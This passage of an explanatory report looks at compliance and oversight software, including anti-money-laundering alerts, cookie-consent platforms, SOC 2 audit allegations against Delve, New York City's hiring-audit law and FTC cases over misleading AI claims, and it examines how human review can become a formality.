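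Even good software produces mostly false alarms when crime is rare. The same paper tested a detection system on synthetic data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious. The system caught 60% of the suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of the innocent ones, so half of its alerts were correct. If only 1% of accounts were suspicious and those rates stayed the same, about 4% of its alerts would be correct. An analyst who dismissed every alert would then be right 96% of the time. Similarly, a loan officer who approves everything a good AI recommends would usually be right.

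Newer software can reduce false alarms. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. In live use, 89% of its alerts proved genuine, compared with 61% for the rules it replaced. Analysts also liked its written explanations, which pointed out warning signs they didn't usually monitor. Fewer false alarms save analysts' time, but a system can also achieve a high share of genuine alerts by flagging only the obvious cases, and that share doesn't measure how many mules it missed.

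The records also take a lot of time. In a 2020 notice, FinCEN assumed that staff need 20 minutes to decide whether a new case deserves a report, and 25 minutes to document a decision not to file. It estimated that they documented about 3.2 million such decisions in 2019. Banks say the whole process takes much longer than FinCEN estimates. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, the Bank Policy Institute put the average at 21.41 hours per filed report, against FinCEN's 1.98. FinCEN's figure excludes time spent running the monitoring system and reviewing alerts, which FinCEN said it lacked the data to estimate.

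### Fear of fines and "crying wolf"

Reviewers can fail by flagging too much as well as by approving too readily. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) argued that large fines make banks report too much. Authorities fined banks for failing to report a transaction that turned out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. Banks therefore report transactions they barely suspect, and investigators struggle to find the important reports.

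In his model, a share α of transactions is money laundering. The bank sees a signal about each one, either high or low, which is correct with probability δ. The chance that a low-signal transaction is nevertheless laundering is:

β = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

Filing a report costs the bank c. If the bank doesn't report a transaction, the government finds out whether it was laundering with probability I, and fines the bank F if it was. The bank will therefore report even low-signal transactions when:

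β × I × F > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank sees 1,080 high signals, of which 90 are laundering, and 8,920 low signals, of which 10 are. A report costs $100, and the government has a 1% chance of discovering whether an unreported transaction was laundering. Ignoring the cost of monitoring, the bank reports the high-signal transactions once the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds $120,000, and about 8% of its reports are then correct. Once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million, it reports all 10,000 transactions. Investigators then learn nothing from a report, because 1% of reported transactions are laundering, the same share as among all transactions.

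Takáts's remedies include lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which would give banks a reason to leave out weak suspicions. A lender faces a similar problem if it punishes loan officers only for AI errors they miss. Officers might refer every slightly doubtful application to a senior colleague, who would not know which ones to read first.

The evidence for Takáts's theory is suggestive. American banks filed about 20,000 more reports each year from 1997 to 2000, and about 45,000 more each year from 2001 to 2004. Meanwhile, fines rose and prosecutions for money laundering fell from their 1999 peak. But prosecutors' priorities changed after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which could explain some of the fall.

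Pressure doesn't always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities took action afterwards, and the additional reports weren't all low-quality. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which fines improve reporting at first and damage it only when they are too high. The Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections.

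American banks are still filing more suspicious activity reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Investigators do use them. Of the criminal investigations the tax authority opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a report from a bank or another business covered by the same law, and 88.6% had such a report linked to the main suspect. The second figure is weaker evidence of usefulness than it looks, since a report can exist without helping the investigation.

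FinCEN also cites a survey in which 91% of the officials who search the reports found them valuable, but it concedes that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system, points out that people who get information for free will naturally say they value it. No published figure shows what share of the 4.8 million reports helped to solve or prevent a crime. Banks must also file a simpler type of report on any cash transaction over $10,000. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's main search portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

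Part of the problem is what regulators reward. In 2018, the banking lobbyist Greg Baer told the Senate that examiners judged banks on their policies, procedures and counts of alerts and reports, and did not consider whether a bank's work had helped catch anyone (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Baer represented banks that wanted lighter rules, but FinCEN now makes a similar criticism.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed moving banks from "check-the-box" compliance towards effectiveness. The proposal also encourages banks to use machine learning and generative AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule* (2026). Once a bank had properly set up its programme, bank regulators could take some kinds of action only over the most serious failures in running it. That should reduce defensive reporting, much as Takáts hoped, but it could also protect a bank with a well-designed programme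 whose analysts dismiss alerts without reading them. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* adds that independent auditors would have to test effectiveness, but could not substitute their own judgement for the bank's design decisions.

Cheaper reports might also mean more of them. A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to guarantee more reports, "not necessarily better and fewer". That forecast follows from Takáts's inequality, in which a lower cost per report, c, makes the bank report at a lower level of suspicion.

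### Cookie banners

Anti-money-laundering software is at least meant to serve the law's purpose, but many buyers of cookie-banner software would prefer that visitors not use their legal right to refuse cookies.

European law requires websites to get consent before storing most tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers follow a person across websites. Consent must be freely given, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count. Many websites buy a consent management platform, software that displays the cookie banner, records the visitor's answer and passes it to advertisers. Websites earn more from advertising when visitors accept, and in 2018 the vendor Quantcast advertised average consent rates above 90%.

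In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined consent banners from five popular vendors on 680 British websites. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions they checked: visitors had to actively consent, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so a website owner who chose the less lawful design would get many more people to accept.

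The vendors influenced that choice. Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022) set up several platforms as a website owner would, and found that the menus and default settings could steer owners towards manipulative banners. An owner without a lawyer might reasonably assume that the default was legal.

Even the consent records were sometimes false. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) studied 1,426 websites that used a common industry format for these records. On 141 of them, the software recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and on 27 it recorded consent after the visitor had explicitly refused. A regulator that inspected only the records would have concluded that all these visitors had agreed.

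Later measurements suggest that a visible "reject" button hasn't solved the problem. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) tested about 97,000 websites automatically and estimated that 65.4% of those with an option to refuse cookies probably still collected data after a visitor used it. They used software to guess each cookie's purpose, so they will have misjudged some sites. The 65.4% isn't comparable with the 11.8%, which was based on how banners looked, not whether websites obeyed visitors' choices.

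Courts and regulators are increasingly enforcing cookie consent rules, mostly against websites. In March 2025, a court in Hanover ruled that a German newspaper publisher had to offer a "reject all" button wherever it offered "accept all". In September 2025, the French data protection authority fined the online shop Shein €150 million, partly because it placed cookies on people's devices after they had clicked "refuse all".

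In May 2025, a Brussels court confirmed a €250,000 fine on IAB Europe, the advertising association that created the common format. The court held the association jointly responsible for the consent records, but not for what advertisers later did with the data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people set their cookie preferences once, for example in a browser, so that websites would no longer control how the question is asked.

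The same software can produce much better banners if the customer has a reason to want them. In 2021, the privacy group noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies, with instructions for correcting their banner settings. The threat was credible enough that the companies fixed 42% of the violations within a month. The fixes took a few minutes in a settings menu and required no new product.

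### SOC 2 reports and the accusations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data. No law requires one, but many American businesses ask to see one before they buy software. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the vendor Scytale advertised on billboards and a truck during a New York technology week in June 2026. Scytale was selling a way to stop losing deals, with the message that your potential customer has just asked for a SOC 2 report and you don't have one.

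A company and an independent accounting firm each write part of a genuine report. The company describes its systems, lists its security controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accounting firm designs and carries out tests of those controls, then writes the results and the overall opinion. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Compliance software can help with the company's part, for instance by connecting to its cloud account and checking daily that encryption is on.

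Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to make this much faster. Its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud marketplace, advertises AI agents that tailor the work to each company, automatic evidence collection and help preparing for audits. It offers the same for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that oversight vendors also sell.

In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers accused the company of selling "fake compliance". In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleged that the company supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself for willing accounting firms to sign. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) also reported the accusations, as allegations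 only.

The post draws on reports that had been accessible through a public spreadsheet. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same clumsily worded sentence about security software. That alone doesn't show that the 493 reports were nearly identical, as has sometimes been claimed. Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. This explanation is reasonable for descriptions of common security measures, since many small software companies use the same few tools.

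Templates are a less convincing explanation for identical test results. According to deepdelver, all 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test certain controls because the company had no security incidents, significant staff changes or departing customers during the audit period. If each company independently had a 95% chance of getting through the period without a significant staff change, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000. The post also describes reports that contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its systems.

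Delve's chief executive told customers that the accusations were false and their audit reports were valid, and described the leaked documents as drafts. If auditors later replaced the standard text with their own findings, the identical drafts would be careless but not fraudulent. Comparing the drafts with the final signed reports and reviewing the auditors' working papers would do much to show whether they did.

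By April 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator had dropped Delve, according to The Tech. That business decision doesn't establish fraud. Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, described the matter as disputed and still unfolding. IANS warns that if the certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

The anonymous author's account of being a customer is revealing even if the accusations about audits are wrong. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 after the author's company mentioned a competitor. The company then adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. Some of its business customers only needed a report on file and accepted the finished one without looking at it. Others asked for proof, and the company lost several of those deals.

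### What separates useful software from empty software

Compliance software does some things that people could never do by hand. No bank could employ enough staff to read every transfer, and a bank that doesn't monitor its transfers can miss large-scale crime. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, American prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years, and that criminals had moved hundreds of millions of dollars through it. Searchable records are useful too. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in 2025.

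It is less clear whether the software saves money. It makes each check cheaper, but banks now make many more checks. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey still employed over 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion. The software probably costs less than doing the same checks by hand, but no bank would have attempted most of those checks without it.

One useful test of compliance software is whether it only gathers evidence or also writes the auditor's conclusions. A program that checks whether encryption is on gives an auditor evidence. If it also writes "no exceptions noted" under the auditor's name, nobody has checked that evidence. AI governance platforms that collect evidence automatically can also be valuable, as long as someone else decides what the evidence proves.

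Separating the two isn't enough. Money-laundering software leaves the verdict to analysts, who still produce millions of reports of uncertain value. Consent platforms leave the decision to visitors, but the vendor and the website design the screen where they make it. A customer can also be honest about its evidence but still collect the wrong kind.

It matters more whether the buyer finds out about mistakes and pays for them. A bank that misses a fraudulent card payment often hears from the customer within days and has to refund the money, so it has a strong reason to buy software that catches fraud. A bank that misses money laundering, which similar software can detect, may never find out, and loses nothing unless the authorities do. A lender is likewise more likely to discover and pay for wrong approvals than wrong refusals, which suggests that oversight software will improve faster at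 preventing bad loans than at protecting good applicants.

Software that writes explanations makes it harder to separate evidence from verdict. The money-mule system helps analysts understand each alert by explaining in writing why it looks suspicious. If the lender's review tool similarly drafted the loan officer's reasons for agreeing with the AI, every approval would come with a thoughtful paragraph that the officer might not have read. The tool could instead show the evidence first and require officers to write their own reasons. That would be slower, and an auditor reading the log might well prefer the drafted version.

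## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer precedent for AI oversight than bank alerts or cookie banners. Since July 2023, it has required some employers to get a yearly outside audit of their hiring software. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law to set up third-party audits of AI systems. The audits look for discrimination by race and sex and don't test human oversight. But an employer can avoid the audit by saying that a person makes the decision, so it has a reason to claim human judgement even if no one exercises it.

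### What the law requires

The law applies to software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation about people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The rules reproduced in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) add a condition about how the employer uses that output. The software counts as an "automated employment decision tool" only if the employer does at least one of these things:

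- relies on the output alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An employer that uses such a tool needs an audit less than a year old. It must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of illegal use is a separate violation. Vendors have no duties under the law, though they can commission audits of their own products.

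The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often each group succeeds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor does the same for each race and for combinations of race and sex, always dividing by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median in place of the selection rate.

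American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. One of the city's worked examples includes a ratio of 0.33, for Asian women whom a tool scored on "culture fit". An employer that published this result could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and the published figure could help someone sue.

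A good ratio is also weak evidence that a tool works. Software that picked applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can also hide disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group scores above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

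Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law doesn't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. The difference can be large, because recruiters can add to the discrimination, as some did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and recruiters then advance 45 of those men and 30 of the women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 1 in an audit of the tool and 0.67 in an audit of the whole process.

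### 391 employers and 18 audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites and job listings as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

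The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know how many of these employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use hiring software at all, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the result private, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit can't be counted as a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

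The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers with bad results were probably less likely to publish them, although Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove this.

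The law was meant to expose discrimination, but it could give employers with the worst audit results a financial reason to keep them private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 5% chance of paying the full amount would expect to lose about $27,000. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case that costs far more.

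### Saying that a person decides

The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can properly say the New York City law doesn't cover them, and so they don't need an audit, as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. This gives employers an incentive to keep humans involved, as does the GDPR's restriction on "solely" automated decisions.

Suppose an employer weights experience at 40%, education at 30% and a software score at 30%. The score isn't the heaviest criterion, so the employer can argue that the software needs no audit. But if all the applicants at this stage have the same degree and about the same experience, the score determines who gets an interview. Another employer that gave the same software's score 50% of the weight would need a yearly audit.

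The claim that a person decides may be sincere, since hiring managers may be no better than the clinicians in the knee study at noticing how much software sways them. The law doesn't require evidence for the claim, so an employer can make it whether its managers study every application or accept the software's ranking in seconds. Even oversight that is purely for show can therefore spare the employer from auditing the software, publishing the results and notifying applicants.

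There was a reason to limit the law's scope, since software is less dangerous when a manager really does decide. Vendors and hiring platforms also told the city that its draft rules were too broad and burdensome. Campaign groups wanted the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it. People who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the rules, so they weren't neutral, but the narrow definition appears in the published text.

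Some employers seem to have misunderstood even this generous test. The Cornell students found employers saying they didn't rely *solely* on software, which isn't enough for an exemption. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. State lawmakers later proposed bills to close the gap. According to Fisher Phillips, the bills would also have let applicants sue the developers and vendors of hiring tools.

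### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the analysis.

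| What the researchers found | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No identifiable date when the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the auditor is supposed to divide by the highest rate. These ratios mostly came from disagreements about which groups to include in the comparison.

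The 53% figure isn't directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' count of nine low ratios in 386 (2.3%), because the two studies counted different things. One audit can contain 20 or more ratios. At a rate of 2.3%, about 38% of audits with 20 independent ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios also come from groups so small that two or three people can change the result, so they don't prove that a tool discriminates.

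About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the city allows when there isn't enough historical data, and the data source for the rest was unclear. The city set no standards for test data. In at least one case, an auditor gave fictional applicants scores from a random number generator, so the audit tested something close to the lottery described earlier. Other test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

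Even real data may come from other employers. An employer can rely on an audit that pools several companies' results if it contributed its own data or hasn't used the tool before. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue's software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, but a company that sets an unusually high cut-off could reject far more applicants from one group than the pooled figures suggest, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit.

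Missing data is a bigger problem. The city requires auditors to leave out applicants whose race or sex they don't know, and to report how many there were. Some audits left out far more people than they counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* succeeded, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie between:

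s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and none advanced, and the upper limit applies if they all belonged to it and all advanced. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, or 27% to 60%. If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the impact ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2, although the published audit would show 0.8.

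Under these limits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. These figures show that many of the reassuring ratios could have been lower if the auditors had included the people they left out, but they don't estimate how many tools discriminate.

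Companies still made strong claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the number of applicants in each group in the public version. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything. News coverage had encouraged such claims by reporting that companies would have to prove their software wasn't racist or sexist, which the law never required.

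### Who hired the auditors

Employers or vendors chose and paid the auditors, which gave auditors an incentive to please the companies they audited. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its rules exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either, but they still allow an auditor that hopes the client will hire it again next year.

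Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Many of the auditors had worked with their clients before. Some also sold advice on managing data or using AI responsibly, and two said this work was more lucrative than the audits. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such ban. Some employers reportedly had another of their own departments do early audits, which the city's independence rules appear to forbid.

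Several interviewees thought a close relationship with clients made for better audits. One said that helping clients organise their data made a proper audit possible. This is plausible, because auditors had great trouble getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the records and worry about revealing trade secrets. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary data.

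But an auditor who depends on a client's cooperation can be tempted to please that client. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could very easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half female. Auditors said that people still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits using inferred data. The interviews can't show how common any of this was, because not every auditor with published work agreed to take part, and those who did had little reason to describe their own bad audits.

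### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

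Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these included doubts about the audits' quality, data and methods, the auditors' independence, and whether companies had posted the results properly. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and has an interest in employers taking the law seriously. The 17 findings were potential violations, and the department hadn't fully investigated each one.

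The 32 companies were also the easy ones to check, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified them as having published audits. Reviewing them could reveal a bad audit, but not a company that had wrongly exempted itself by saying its managers made the decisions.

The department relied mostly on complaints to find those companies, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would have missed many cases, since applicants can't easily complain about software that nobody has told them about.

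The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because the department had hardly looked for any. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and monitor whether companies renewed their audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding likely violators without waiting for complaints, or to study why it received so few.

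That may change under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy, which emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The extra resources should help the department check published audits, but to challenge an exemption it would still have to find out how managers use the software.

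### What the law achieved

Local Law 144 made some useful information public. Gerchick and colleagues could not have collected the 116 audits they criticised without it, and more than half of those audits included a ratio that could embarrass the employer. The law also required auditors to report how many applicants they had left out, which let the researchers show that many ratios were unreliable.

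The law also created work for a new kind of auditor. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms that had carried out the published audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, draws on the law and their own experience to set out criteria for audits. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues called the law "the first pancake", which usually turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Other interviewees said that the law had persuaded clients to discuss how they used AI and to document their systems for the first time. These benefits are plausible, but the people who reported them sell audits.

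Nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, but its human recruiters might be more or less biased than the software. Measuring the effect would require hiring results from before and after the law, including from employers that claimed an exemption, and the law doesn't require those employers to publish anything.

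## Can false claims about oversight be punished?

New York's hiring law places no duties on vendors, but they still have to obey general laws against deceptive advertising. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used one of those laws against accessiBe. The company sold a software add-on as a way to comply with a technical standard, much as oversight vendors now sell products as a way to comply with Article 14.

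### One line of code

accessiBe's add-on, accessWidget, is supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities, such as blind people whose software reads the screen aloud. The usual benchmark is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of testable requirements. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe told website owners that they only had to install one line of code. The site would meet 30% of the requirements immediately, and AI would take care of the other 70% within 48 hours, for $490 a year.

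The FTC alleged that many sites with the add-on still failed basic requirements. The software described a picture of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". Some people who navigate by keyboard couldn't get out of a search box. In a mortgage calculator, a screen reader announced the down payment as "text" instead of 20%. accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked by hand.

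accessiBe had also paid for reviews that looked independent. One cost $1,900, and accessiBe approved it before publication. The company hired a marketing firm to produce more of them and push criticism down Google's search results.

accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations, though CTech reports that it "completely denies" them. No court tested the evidence. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which lasts 20 years, accessiBe can't say its product makes any website compliant unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". That means tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. accessiBe also has to keep any test results that contradict its claims.

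### What makes a claim unlawful

American law forbids claims likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A true claim can also break this rule if it gives a false impression. For example, accessiBe's product didn't fix videos or PDF files without extra services, and the FTC said the company had buried this in places like its terms of service.

A claim is also unlawful if the company lacked adequate evidence when making it. A vendor that advertises a catch rate therefore can't protect itself by not testing that rate.

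The evidence needed depends on the claim. Pieces Technologies sells AI that drafts clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In other words, it claimed that its AI almost never made serious false statements. In 2024, the Texas attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate".

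Suppose the rate meant one bad summary in 100,000. Someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident of it. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. A vendor could support a claim about its reviewers' catch rate with much less work, because 100 planted errors are enough to tell a 70% catch rate from a 20% one.

Pieces settled by promising either to explain what its figures meant or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company paid nothing and told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing". The settlement doesn't establish how often the AI made things up.

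### Has enforcement weakened?

The accessiBe case began under the Biden administration, but the FTC voted 3–0 to finalise the order after Donald Trump returned to office. In August 2025, the FTC also finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text, because the model had been trained on academic writing. A catch rate measured under a light workload could mislead lenders in the same way.

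The FTC has retreated somewhat. In December 2025, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, saying that the order burdened AI innovation. But the Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool, so cancelling the order doesn't suggest that the FTC now tolerates false claims about what a tool can do.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority gained the power in April 2025 to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. A lender misled by a vendor isn't a consumer, so it would have to rely on older rules about advertising to businesses, which can be enforced only through the courts. EU law also treats the two kinds of buyer separately. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case in June 2025 against the Chinese AI company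 DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

### Three claims and the legal test

"Our tool guarantees compliance with Article 14" is the easiest claim to disprove. No tool can carry out the lender's own duties, so a regulator would need little more than the advertisement and the text of the Act to show that the claim is false. A careful vendor can avoid this problem by using the similar-sounding phrase "designed for the AI Act", which commits the vendor to almost nothing.

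A vendor that says "Our reviewers catch 70% of the AI's errors" is making a claim about results, so it needs a test to support it. The same applies to WalkMe's claim that its prompts reduce automation bias. WalkMe may have unpublished evidence, but a regulator could ask to see it.

The claim "A human reviews every decision" is much harder to challenge. If officers open every application and click a button, it is literally true whether they catch 70% of the errors or none. A regulator could argue that customers take "reviews" to mean that someone reads the file. That argument would be strong if reviews averaged 1.2 seconds, as ProPublica reported at Cigna, but much weaker if they averaged 30 seconds, because an officer could have looked at the file in that time and still missed the mistake.

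The regulator would also have to show that the claim was likely to mislead someone. A lender that only wants a complete log knows what it is buying, so the vendor hasn't deceived it. But if the lender tells a rejected applicant that an officer reviewed the decision, the applicant may believe that someone checked it for mistakes and so not challenge it.

Deception law can therefore make publishing a measurement riskier than publishing none. Texas could question Pieces' error rate because Pieces had stated one. A rival that said only that doctors check every summary would have given the attorney general no number to dispute.

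### Customers and investors

Private individuals can act as well as regulators. According to the law firm Fredrikson, people have sued scores of accessiBe's customers over inaccessible websites, even though these businesses had paid for a product sold with a promise of compliance.

A customer can sue its vendor without waiting for a regulator, either for breaking a promise in their contract or sometimes for misleading it into signing. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, lists a report of a class action against accessiBe from July 2024, six months before the FTC announced its case. But software contracts often exclude promises made in advertising and limit damages to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, an accessiBe customer on the standard plan who spent $20,000 defending a lawsuit could recover only $490.

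Investors can sue if a company's false statements cost them money, and securities regulators can act too. In January 2025, the American securities regulator found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the product eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed human help. This is the reverse of humanwashing, since Presto hid its human workers to make the AI look better. A company that exaggerated its human oversight could break the same rules, but only if investors cared about the catch rate, or at least about the lawsuits a low one might cause.

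### Mobley v. Workday

Someone harmed by a decision usually has no contract with the vendor, so they can't sue it for breach of contract. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, is trying a different kind of claim. He applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, and every employer rejected him, often within minutes, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

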